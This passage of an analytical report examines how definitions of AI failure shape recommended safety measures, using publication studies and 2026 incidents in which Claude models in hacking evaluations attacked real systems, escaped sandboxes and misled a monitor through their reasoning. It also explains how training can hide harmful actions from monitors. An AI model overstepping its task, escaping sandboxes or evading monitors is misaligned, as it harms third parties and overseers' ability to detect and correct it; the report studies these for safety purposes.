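The news data are therefore more useful for identifying responses that frameworks tend to overlook than for measuring how common each response is. Most of the advice omits lawsuits and compensation, whatever their exact share of the labels.

### What researchers publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, searched 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and found 1,178 about safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing, and most of it dealt with models before release. Only 4% of all the companies' papers, and 6% of the universities', covered high-risk areas of use such as medicine,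 finance, misinformation and persuasion.

Both percentages are probably too low because they depend on a short list of search words. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, so one that mentioned only doctors and patients could be missing. An OpenAI model used each safety paper's title and abstract to assign it to a single subject, so a paper about both training and monitoring appears under only one.

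Publications are also an imperfect guide to which remedies companies rely on. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderating and filtering content, although companies use both widely in their products.

Alignment accounts for 9 of the 831 mitigations in the frameworks, but it is one of the companies' two main research subjects. Delaney and colleagues sampled 80 company papers and put 39% in a category for improving how models learn from human feedback, which is a form of alignment research. Another 24% were about interpreting what happens inside models.

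The people who write frameworks and the people who write these papers probably fear some of the same failures, since many of them are worried about the same advanced models. They differ more in what their jobs let them do. A researcher can publish a new training method, while a government body can tell a company to arrange an audit. This probably explains at least part of the difference in the remedies they recommend.

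An older, broader review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), examined 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers from a search that ended in November 2023. It sorted the papers by eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled images in a program's training data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes systems that resist correction. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), a shorter article about the review, adds that about two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete mitigations and that very few dealt explicitly with extinction.

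The review is good evidence against the idea that safety research is mostly about extinction, but its search partly determined the mix of risks it found. The search required a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". "Robust" brings in many papers about noise, but the reviewers didn't search for "recovery" or "resilience". They also excluded papers whose findings applied to only one field of use. Anyone who counts safety papers has to make choices like these, and so has to take a position in the dispute Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe over what AI safety is.

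Another problem is that two of the eight risk types, "lack of monitoring" and "lack of control enforcement", include the remedy in their names. A paper about a lack of monitoring will almost inevitably recommend better monitoring. Anyone who used these categories to measure how closely remedies follow from risks would find a strong link created by the labels.

### Naming a harm without proposing its remedy

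The closest thing to a direct test is a later comparison by the same two researchers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026). *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics, whose contributors study subjects such as discrimination and accountability. One of the researchers recorded the risks and mitigations in each paper, based on its title and abstract.

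AI ethics and AI safety researchers often share a concern but respond to it differently. Both groups worry about weak governance of AI, for instance. Ethics researchers mostly want someone to be liable and accountable for harm, while safety researchers mostly want systems to stay technically reliable throughout their use. Methods that involve the people affected appear almost only in the ethics papers, and most methods for studying a model's internal workings appear only in the safety papers.

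The data fit two explanations. Definitions may shape recommendations, in which case "weak governance" could cover two definitions of failure, that nobody answers for the harm or that the system breaks down. Or researchers in each field may simply use the tools they learned.

Another result is harder to reconcile with a tight link between definition and recommendation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 163 papers that engaged seriously with the other field or combined concerns from both, and divided them into three groups according to how they did so. Papers in these groups named discrimination and related harms as a risk more often than papers that kept to their own field (42% to 50%, compared with 35%), but proposed the matching remedy, methods for fairness and inclusion, less often (18% to 25%, compared with 30%). The pattern was similar for harms from automated decisions and methods that make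 such decisions easier to understand.

The individual differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Papers that discuss two fields may also be more likely to contain arguments than new techniques. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that an author who names a harm will recommend the obvious response.

### A recommendation that changed after incidents

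Comparing two editions of one document avoids some of these problems. The 2025 edition of the Singapore research agenda had three areas: assessing risk, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The 2026 edition, which followed a meeting that May, added societal resilience as a fourth because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. The new area covers monitoring how AI spreads and behaves across society, responding to incidents, and building institutions and infrastructure for AI agents.

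In this case, events seem to have changed the recommendation without a new definition of failure. For example, the 2026 edition kept the 2025 wording for loss of control. Resilience was not a new idea either, since Bernardi and colleagues had argued for societal adaptation in 2024. The incidents apparently persuaded people to give more weight to a remedy they already knew about.

The contributors also wrote that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, the incidents happened partly because companies did not try hard enough to prevent them, and the remedy would be accountability as much as resilience. Open models were also catching up with the most advanced ones, which makes prevention harder. Because several things changed in the same year, nobody can tell from one document how much each of them mattered.

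### Other reasons for the same pattern

Commercial incentives could explain why companies concentrate on work before release. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed usage records may reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, so a company facing lawsuits has little reason to publish them. Delaney and colleagues analysed how each kind of safety research could improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulations or make its products more useful. Training with human feedback started as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would want to fund it under almost any definition of failure.

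In 2024, Delaney and colleagues also used this analysis to predict that companies would not gain much more reason to study interactions between AI systems, deliberately created examples of misaligned models, or systems that are safe by design. If companies published a great deal on these subjects without any new commercial or legal reason, incentives would look less important as an explanation.

Universities also publish little about AI in use, and incentives alone do not explain why. Strauss and colleagues say that university researchers cannot get the data because companies keep the records of how people use their systems. That is plausible, and it would mean that companies and universities neglect the same subject for different reasons.

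Strauss and colleagues also blame an "x-risk" ideology, meaning a focus on unlikely but catastrophic future events. This explanation is largely compatible with the central claim, because people who think the main danger is a powerful model acting on its own are defining failure in a way that gives them a reason to study the model before release. They do not show how much of the companies' focus comes from this belief and how much comes from money, since both would lead to the same research.

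The methods available to researchers could explain both how they define failure and what they recommend, contrary to the central claim that the definition decides the recommendation. In their review of 383 papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found that theoretical papers mostly offered general frameworks and recommendations, while applied papers mostly offered algorithms. Someone who trains models can easily measure an error rate and propose better training, and may define failure as a rate because those are the tools they have.

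Social ties could have the same effect. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a community sustained by online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It gives the imagined example of a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. This student would probably learn what counts as failure and what to do about it from the same people at the same time.

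Funding helped this community grow. The Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, was a large donor in 2022 until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think that funding and social differences may be the main causes of open conflict between safety and ethics researchers, but they left both out of their study.

Ahmed and colleagues show how shared values could lead to shared technical solutions, but not how often this happens. They did not examine other communities in depth, though researchers in ethics or aviation also learn from their friends and depend on funders. People may also join a community because they already find its arguments convincing.

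### How to separate cause from correlation

Even a count that did record definitions could mislead. Suppose that someone collects 200 papers, half from companies and half from policy institutes, and notes which of them recommend better training:

| | Papers that define failure as a rate | Papers that define failure as one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| From companies | 56 of 80 recommend better training (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
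| From policy institutes | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| All papers | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |

Among the companies' papers, those that use a rate recommend better training just as often as the rest, and the same is true among the policy institutes' papers. Overall, papers that use a rate recommend it twice as often (bottom row), but that difference comes entirely from where the authors work.

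A better study would compare papers from similar employers, funders and disciplines, and use two teams of readers. One team would see only each paper's definition and the other only its recommendations, so a reader who expected a link between them could not create it through the labelling. The study would still miss any cause that nobody recorded, and it could not show whether authors chose the definition or the remedy first.

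An experiment could test whether the definition of failure changes which mitigations people recommend. The organisers would give every participant the same description of an AI system, the same test results and 100 points to divide among prevention, detection and recovery. They would tell a randomly chosen half that the system has failed if its error rate exceeds a limit, and the rest that it has failed if it causes a single catastrophe. Random assignment would spread people with similar employers, training and friends about evenly between the two groups, so a clear difference in how the groups divided their points would have to come from the definition.

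This would not need many people. If the points participants give to recovery have a standard deviation of 20, then 64 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With larger groups, the organisers could compare company engineers, academics and policy researchers to see whether the definition or the profession matters more.

The organisers could test for influence in the other direction by asking another group which remedies they favour and, some weeks later, letting them choose a definition. If people who already favoured recovery tended to pick a definition that makes recovery look worthwhile, preferences also shape definitions.

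An afternoon exercise may not reflect how people behave when their jobs and grants are at stake, so researchers should also look for sudden changes in real life. The collapse of FTX cut off a source of money for reasons unrelated to anyone's definition of failure. Comparing the later work of people who lost grants with that of similar people who had other funders would show how much the money affected their work.

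The effect of definitions could be tested if the organisers of a popular safety benchmark changed its counting rule, for example from the average share of bad answers to whether a model gives any bad answer in 1,000 attempts. Developers who depend on that benchmark would face a different definition of failure, while their funders, staff and tools stayed the same. If they then moved from better training to stronger filters, and developers who use other benchmarks did not, that would be good evidence that the definition had changed their choice of mitigation.

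## When definitions call for opposite measures

Counts of papers compare different authors writing about different failures. Applying different definitions to the same event can also show what a definition does. Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 are suitable for this. In each, a Claude model that was supposed to attack a practice target attacked real computer systems instead.

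### Four incidents, five verdicts

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours, in which models took security tests built by the same outside firm. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access and did not limit where they could search, but a configuration error had left them connected.

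Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but treated it as part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model first concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet, and stopped attacking when it found out otherwise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

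In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* treated the three incidents the company then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers then reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now also blames two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Misalignment calls for different training in addition to the better-isolated tests that an operational failure calls for.

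The incident rate looks negligible or alarming depending on the denominator. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) gives the July count as six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found only the seven runs, or about 1 in 69 million, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, where an automated auditor tried to bring out bad behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. A reader may see no need for a remedy at 1 in 69 million but will want to retrain the model at 82%.

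If failure means a successful attack on the model, Claude did not fail, because the testers had asked it to hack and nobody tricked it. This definition favours filters, and Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. But testers switch these filters off because the filters would also block the test.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests deaths or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so none of the incidents was a catastrophe by California's standard. But partly because of them, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". That supports limiting what a model can reach during dangerous tests.

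The damage was partly reversible. The repository removed the malicious package in less than an hour, and a company with backups can restore deleted records. Copying people's data is harder to undo. No organisation seems to have been damaged beyond recovery. The remedies that matter here are backups, quick cancellation of stolen credentials, and storing less personal data.

Whether people lost control in these incidents depends on the definition. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would count them as loss of control because the models operated beyond their intended scope. The 2026 International AI Safety Report would not, because anyone could have easily ended the runs. Nobody noticed in time to stop the models, although they did not hide what they did. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The remedy is live monitoring, and Anthropic has added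 monitors that halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet.

A company with enough money could adopt all of these remedies. It would still have to decide how much of each to use, and some of them interfere with each other.

### What a lower rate shows

Newer models have done much better in tests of similar behaviour. Anthropic put several models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

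The drop from 39% is large enough to be a real improvement on this test. The gap between 3.3% and 3.1% is too small to interpret, since detecting it reliably would take more than 120,000 scenarios per model.

For someone who counts disasters, a lower rate mostly delays the first one. If every scenario carries the same independent risk, a model with a 39% rate is more likely than not to leave the sandbox within two opportunities. At a 3.1% rate, reaching that point takes 23 opportunities, and the chance that the model has left at least once after 100 is about 96%.

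A low failure rate on one test is also weak evidence of a low rate on a slightly different test. In another of Anthropic's sandbox tests, which used ordinary coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape, although it did something severely harmful in a third of the simulated hacking exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to escape 70% of the time in the sandbox test but did something severely harmful in only 27% of the hacking exercises.

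According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they know they are being tested. In the simulated hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that the environment was fake, so they might behave better in the real world than they did in the exercise. But Mythos 5 also wrote that its environment was fake during the original incident, when the environment was real.

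### Fewer visible failures, fewer warnings

Someone who defines failure as a rate wants fewer bad outputs, while detection depends on the remaining ones being easy to spot. Training can reduce the visible failure rate by making a model behave better or by making its bad behaviour harder to see, and no one can tell which has happened from the rate alone.

A hypothetical agent takes 1,000 harmful actions a year and mentions the harm in its written reasoning for 800 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions that the agent mentions and 10% of the rest, so it catches 740 and misses 260. The developer then trains the agent on examples that the monitor flagged. The agent now takes 700 harmful actions a year but mentions the harm in only 100, so the monitor catches 150 and misses 550. Measured failures have fallen by about 80% and actual failures by 30%, but the number the monitor misses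 has more than doubled.

The 2026 incidents do not show that training caused this, but they show how much detection can depend on what a model writes. Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the old transcripts to see what it would have caught. The monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if the model had not noticed and described the harm. Mythos 5's written reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as a simulation. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

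Because a monitor that reads the reasoning can miss one of these incidents and a monitor that ignores it can miss the other, developers could run both and investigate when they disagree. They could also avoid training a model directly on what its monitors flag, though this would leave some known bad behaviour uncorrected so that it stays detectable. That is sensible if the behaviour is minor and the monitor is the main protection against something worse.

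### Stricter filters and more refusals

Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Dangerous requests are so rare that nearly all the additional blocked requests are harmless.

Take a service that receives 100 million requests, of which 100 are dangerous:

| | Lenient filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests stopped | 95 | 99 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 5 | 1 |
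| Harmless requests blocked | 200,000 | 2 million |

The strict filter stops four more dangerous requests but produces 1.8 million more refusals, or 450,000 for each additional dangerous request stopped. If a mistaken refusal wastes a dollar's worth of someone's time, stopping each of those requests costs $450,000. That is far too expensive for preventing one fraudulent email but very cheap for withholding the last step of a biological weapon. A reader who counts errors and a reader who counts disasters can therefore choose different filters even if they agree on every number in the table.

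Ziegler and colleagues' filter for fictional injuries rejected about a quarter of harmless passages for this reason. Companies face the same choice with their main products. Anthropic sells its most capable model in two versions: Fable, which is available to everyone, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards and is available only to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable 5's filters conservatively so that it could release the model quickly. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests, and a less capable model answered instead.

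Better filters ease the conflict. Pogorelec writes that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as strong. If Anthropic is right, it improved the filter as well as moving the threshold. But whoever sets the better filter's threshold still has to weigh missed dangers against mistaken refusals.

Anthropic made a similar choice in training Mythos 5. It trained one version with exercises that were impossible for a legitimate reason, where the model earned a reward only for accepting failure, and another version without them. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more of this kind of training scored an average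 of 2.8 out of 10 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model (lower is better).

### Restricted access and slower defenders

Keeping a dangerous model away from most people reduces the number of uses that could cause a disaster. But an AI system that finds security flaws is useful to both criminals and the people who repair software. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities. He also said that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer bugs to find.

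The effect of a restriction depends on whom it delays. Suppose 10,000 organisations use software with a serious flaw. Defenders can repair 1,000 systems a month with a new AI model and 200 without it. Criminals can exploit the flaw once they have an equally capable model, which they will get in six months if the developer doesn't release this one.

| Who gets the model now | Repaired before criminals can attack | Total exposure (organisations × months) |
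|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 50,000 |
| Defenders only | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Nobody for six months | 1,200 | about 39,000 |

Giving the model to defenders first is by far the best option, while withholding it from everyone is only somewhat better than releasing it to everyone. The advantage of giving it to defenders first shrinks quickly if vetting is slow. If approved defenders could repair only 300 systems a month during the first six months, total exposure would be about 34,000.

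Anthropic first limited Mythos 5 to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, then widened access through verification programmes. The US government imposed a blunter restriction, ordering the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled the models for every customer, including defenders, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*.

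The wider dispute is over how much society should rely on restriction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad portfolio of defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these and want it to become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, and think the speed of AI's effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast models improve. They criticise people who treat slowing AI down as the main way to keep society safe, though they agree that it can provide valuable time.

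Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that resilience is no use after extinction. Others object to the pace of gradual policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for starting with transparency laws and adding stricter rules as evidence comes in. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that this is dangerously slow if powerful AI is one or two years away, as Amodei estimates. Anthropic also supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown in development, partly to give safety research time to catch up.

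Much of this disagreement arises because people have different failures in mind. For most cyberattacks, Kapoor and colleagues have the better case, because victims can recover and the tools will spread anyway. For an irreversible failure, the case for restriction is stronger, though it depends on whether such a failure is likely and how long a restriction would last. Kapoor and colleagues asked AI agents to do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is only a weak reason to expect more time before such a failure, since the next generation of agents may do better.

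Advocates of resilience and advocates of a slowdown also need each other more than their dispute suggests. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can protect it against the risks. If they are right, building resilience will take time that a slowdown could provide, and those who want a slowdown should plan how to use that time.

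### Trust in recovery and releases that nobody can undo

A developer that expects to repair any damage quickly has less reason to hold a model back. This reasoning holds only as long as the developer keeps the means of repair, which the release itself could take away.

Suppose criminals use each new method of misusing a company's model ten times a day, and the company takes five days to notice and block it, so each method causes 50 misuses. This record doesn't show that publishing the model's weights is safe, because the company could then no longer block anything, and the same method would cause 3,650 misuses in the first year.

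Evidence that people recovered from earlier incidents doesn't show that they could recover from a different kind of incident, or from one that happens after the developer has given up control. It is easy to assume otherwise because the evidence is usually genuine.

One safeguard is to make separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does for harm that its models might cause inside the company. A reader can then accept that monitoring and repair would deal with the reversible threats and still reject the argument about the irreversible ones.

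Resilience measures, such as repairing hospital software, can also make a release safer, but only if they are in place before the release, so a developer that relies on them should check that they are.

### Layers that fail together

The usual compromise between definitions is to use several protective measures at once. A company trains its model to behave well, filters requests, monitors actions and keeps backups. Supporters of each definition get something they want, and no single measure has to be perfect. If three measures each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail at once 0.1% of the time.

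The result of that calculation depends heavily on the layers failing independently. Suppose instead that one cause, such as a model that deceives everyone, defeats all three layers 2% of the time. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as before. But all three now fail together about 2.05% of the time, about 20 times as often as when they failed independently.

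| Protection | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1% |
| Three layers with a shared weakness | 2.05% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that has the same weakness and fails 10% of the time | 2.0% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer that lacks the weakness and fails 30% of the time | 0.6% |

A mediocre layer that fails for different reasons from the other layers adds much more protection here than a good one that fails for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this idea in a theoretical analysis of which alignment techniques are likely to fail under the same conditions. It recommends more research into techniques whose failures do not coincide with those of the leading ones. The paper describes its analysis as exploratory and covers only a sample of techniques, so it is stronger evidence that overlapping failures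 matter than that any particular techniques should be combined.

The Claude incidents show how layers of protection can share a weakness. Describing the job as a hacking exercise undermined several of them at once. The testers had switched off the filters because the exercise required hacking. Mythos 5 dismissed signs that its targets were real as part of the exercise, and its reasoning later misled the monitor too. Anthropic also tested a classifier that normally checks each action of its coding agent. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because the classifier had instructions to allow such exercises.

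Proper isolation from the internet would have worked regardless of what the model or the monitor concluded, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. But all four tests came from one firm and had a similar error, so even isolation was less independent across tests than it might have seemed.

### One budget with three best answers

Layers cost money, so even someone who wants all of them has to decide how much to spend on each. A company whose AI agents manage bookings for a group of hospitals might have $3 million to spend on safety, in steps of $1 million. It could train the agents better, limit their access, or improve its backups. The agents sometimes cause outages that shut down the whole booking system, and some of these outages permanently destroy records.

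| Spending on the measure | Training: wrong bookings per 1,000 | Access limits: yearly chance of an outage | Backups: chance that an outage destroys records for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 8% | 50% |
| $1 million | 12 | 4% | 10% |
| $2 million | 8 | 3% | 5% |
| $3 million | 6 | 2.5% | 4% |

The company should spend everything on training if failure means the rate of wrong bookings, and everything on access limits if it means a single outage. If failure means the permanent loss of records, the company should split the money, because the chance of permanent loss is the chance of an outage multiplied by the chance that the outage destroys records. The best split is $1 million for access limits and $2 million for backups, which gives a 4% chance of an outage and a 5% chance that the outage destroys records, for a 0.2% chance of permanent loss.

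| Best plan for | Wrong bookings per 1,000 | Yearly chance of an outage | Yearly chance of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest wrong bookings (all on training) | 6 | 8% | 4% |
| Fewest outages (all on access limits) | 20 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Least permanent loss ($1 million on limits, $2 million on backups) | 20 | 4% | 0.2% |
| $1 million on each | 12 | 4% | 0.4% |

The plan with the fewest wrong bookings makes permanent loss 20 times as likely as the safest plan does. A manager who saw only the booking figures would think it was the best of the four plans.

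The company could combine the definitions by limiting the chance of the worst outcome and improving the average outcome within that limit. If it accepts up to a 0.5% yearly chance of permanent loss, the best plan is to spend $1 million on each measure. If it accepts only 0.25%, it can't afford any training.

Another option is to put a price on each failure. Suppose the hospitals make a million bookings a year, a wrong booking costs $50 and an outage costs $20 million. If losing the records for good would cost an extra $100 million, spending equally on all three measures gives the lowest expected cost. At $300 million, the plan with the least permanent loss is cheaper. The two plans cost the same at $200 million, so people who disagree about which plan to choose can at least see that they disagree about whether the extra cost of permanent loss is above or below that figure.

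The example assumes that the measures do not interfere with one another. If strict access limits slowed the staff who restore records, the backups would be less effective than the table shows, and the company would have to recalculate.

### Choosing a definition and stating it

No formula can say which failures matter most, since that is partly a question of values. But a researcher or developer can make the choice in an order that exposes the conflicts early:

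1. Describe the worst outcome that the system could plausibly cause, and ask who could recover from it, with what tools and how long it would take. If nobody could, an average is the wrong measure for that outcome.
2. Ask how much damage one decision can do before anyone corrects the system. If the answer is very little, a failure rate is probably enough.
3. If several kinds of failure matter, set limits for the ones that people could not tolerate, and improve the average for the rest. Where people can agree on prices, use the prices instead.
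4. For each proposed measure, estimate its effect under the definitions that were not chosen. Check whether it hides warnings, blocks harmless work, delays defenders or gives up a means of recovery.
5. If the plan depends on several layers, look for one event that would defeat them all, and test for it directly.
6. Publish the definition, the threshold and the result that would have changed the decision.

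Developers often don't say what test result would cross a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its higher threshold for biological weapons, but asks what score would have crossed it. The company reported, for example, that no expert team working with the model had produced a plan that scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Unless outsiders know whether a 4 or an 8 would have changed the decision, they can't tell how close the model came, and the company could change the threshold next time without anyone noticing.

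The booking company could state its choice in a few sentences: "We define failure as the permanent loss of patients' records, and we accept at most a 0.5% chance of it per year. Within that limit, we try to reduce wrong bookings. We assume that outages come from agents with too much access, and we have not considered sabotage. We did not try to minimise short outages. If we had, we would have spent more on access limits." A hospital that can't cope with even a short outage could then see that the plan does not suit it.
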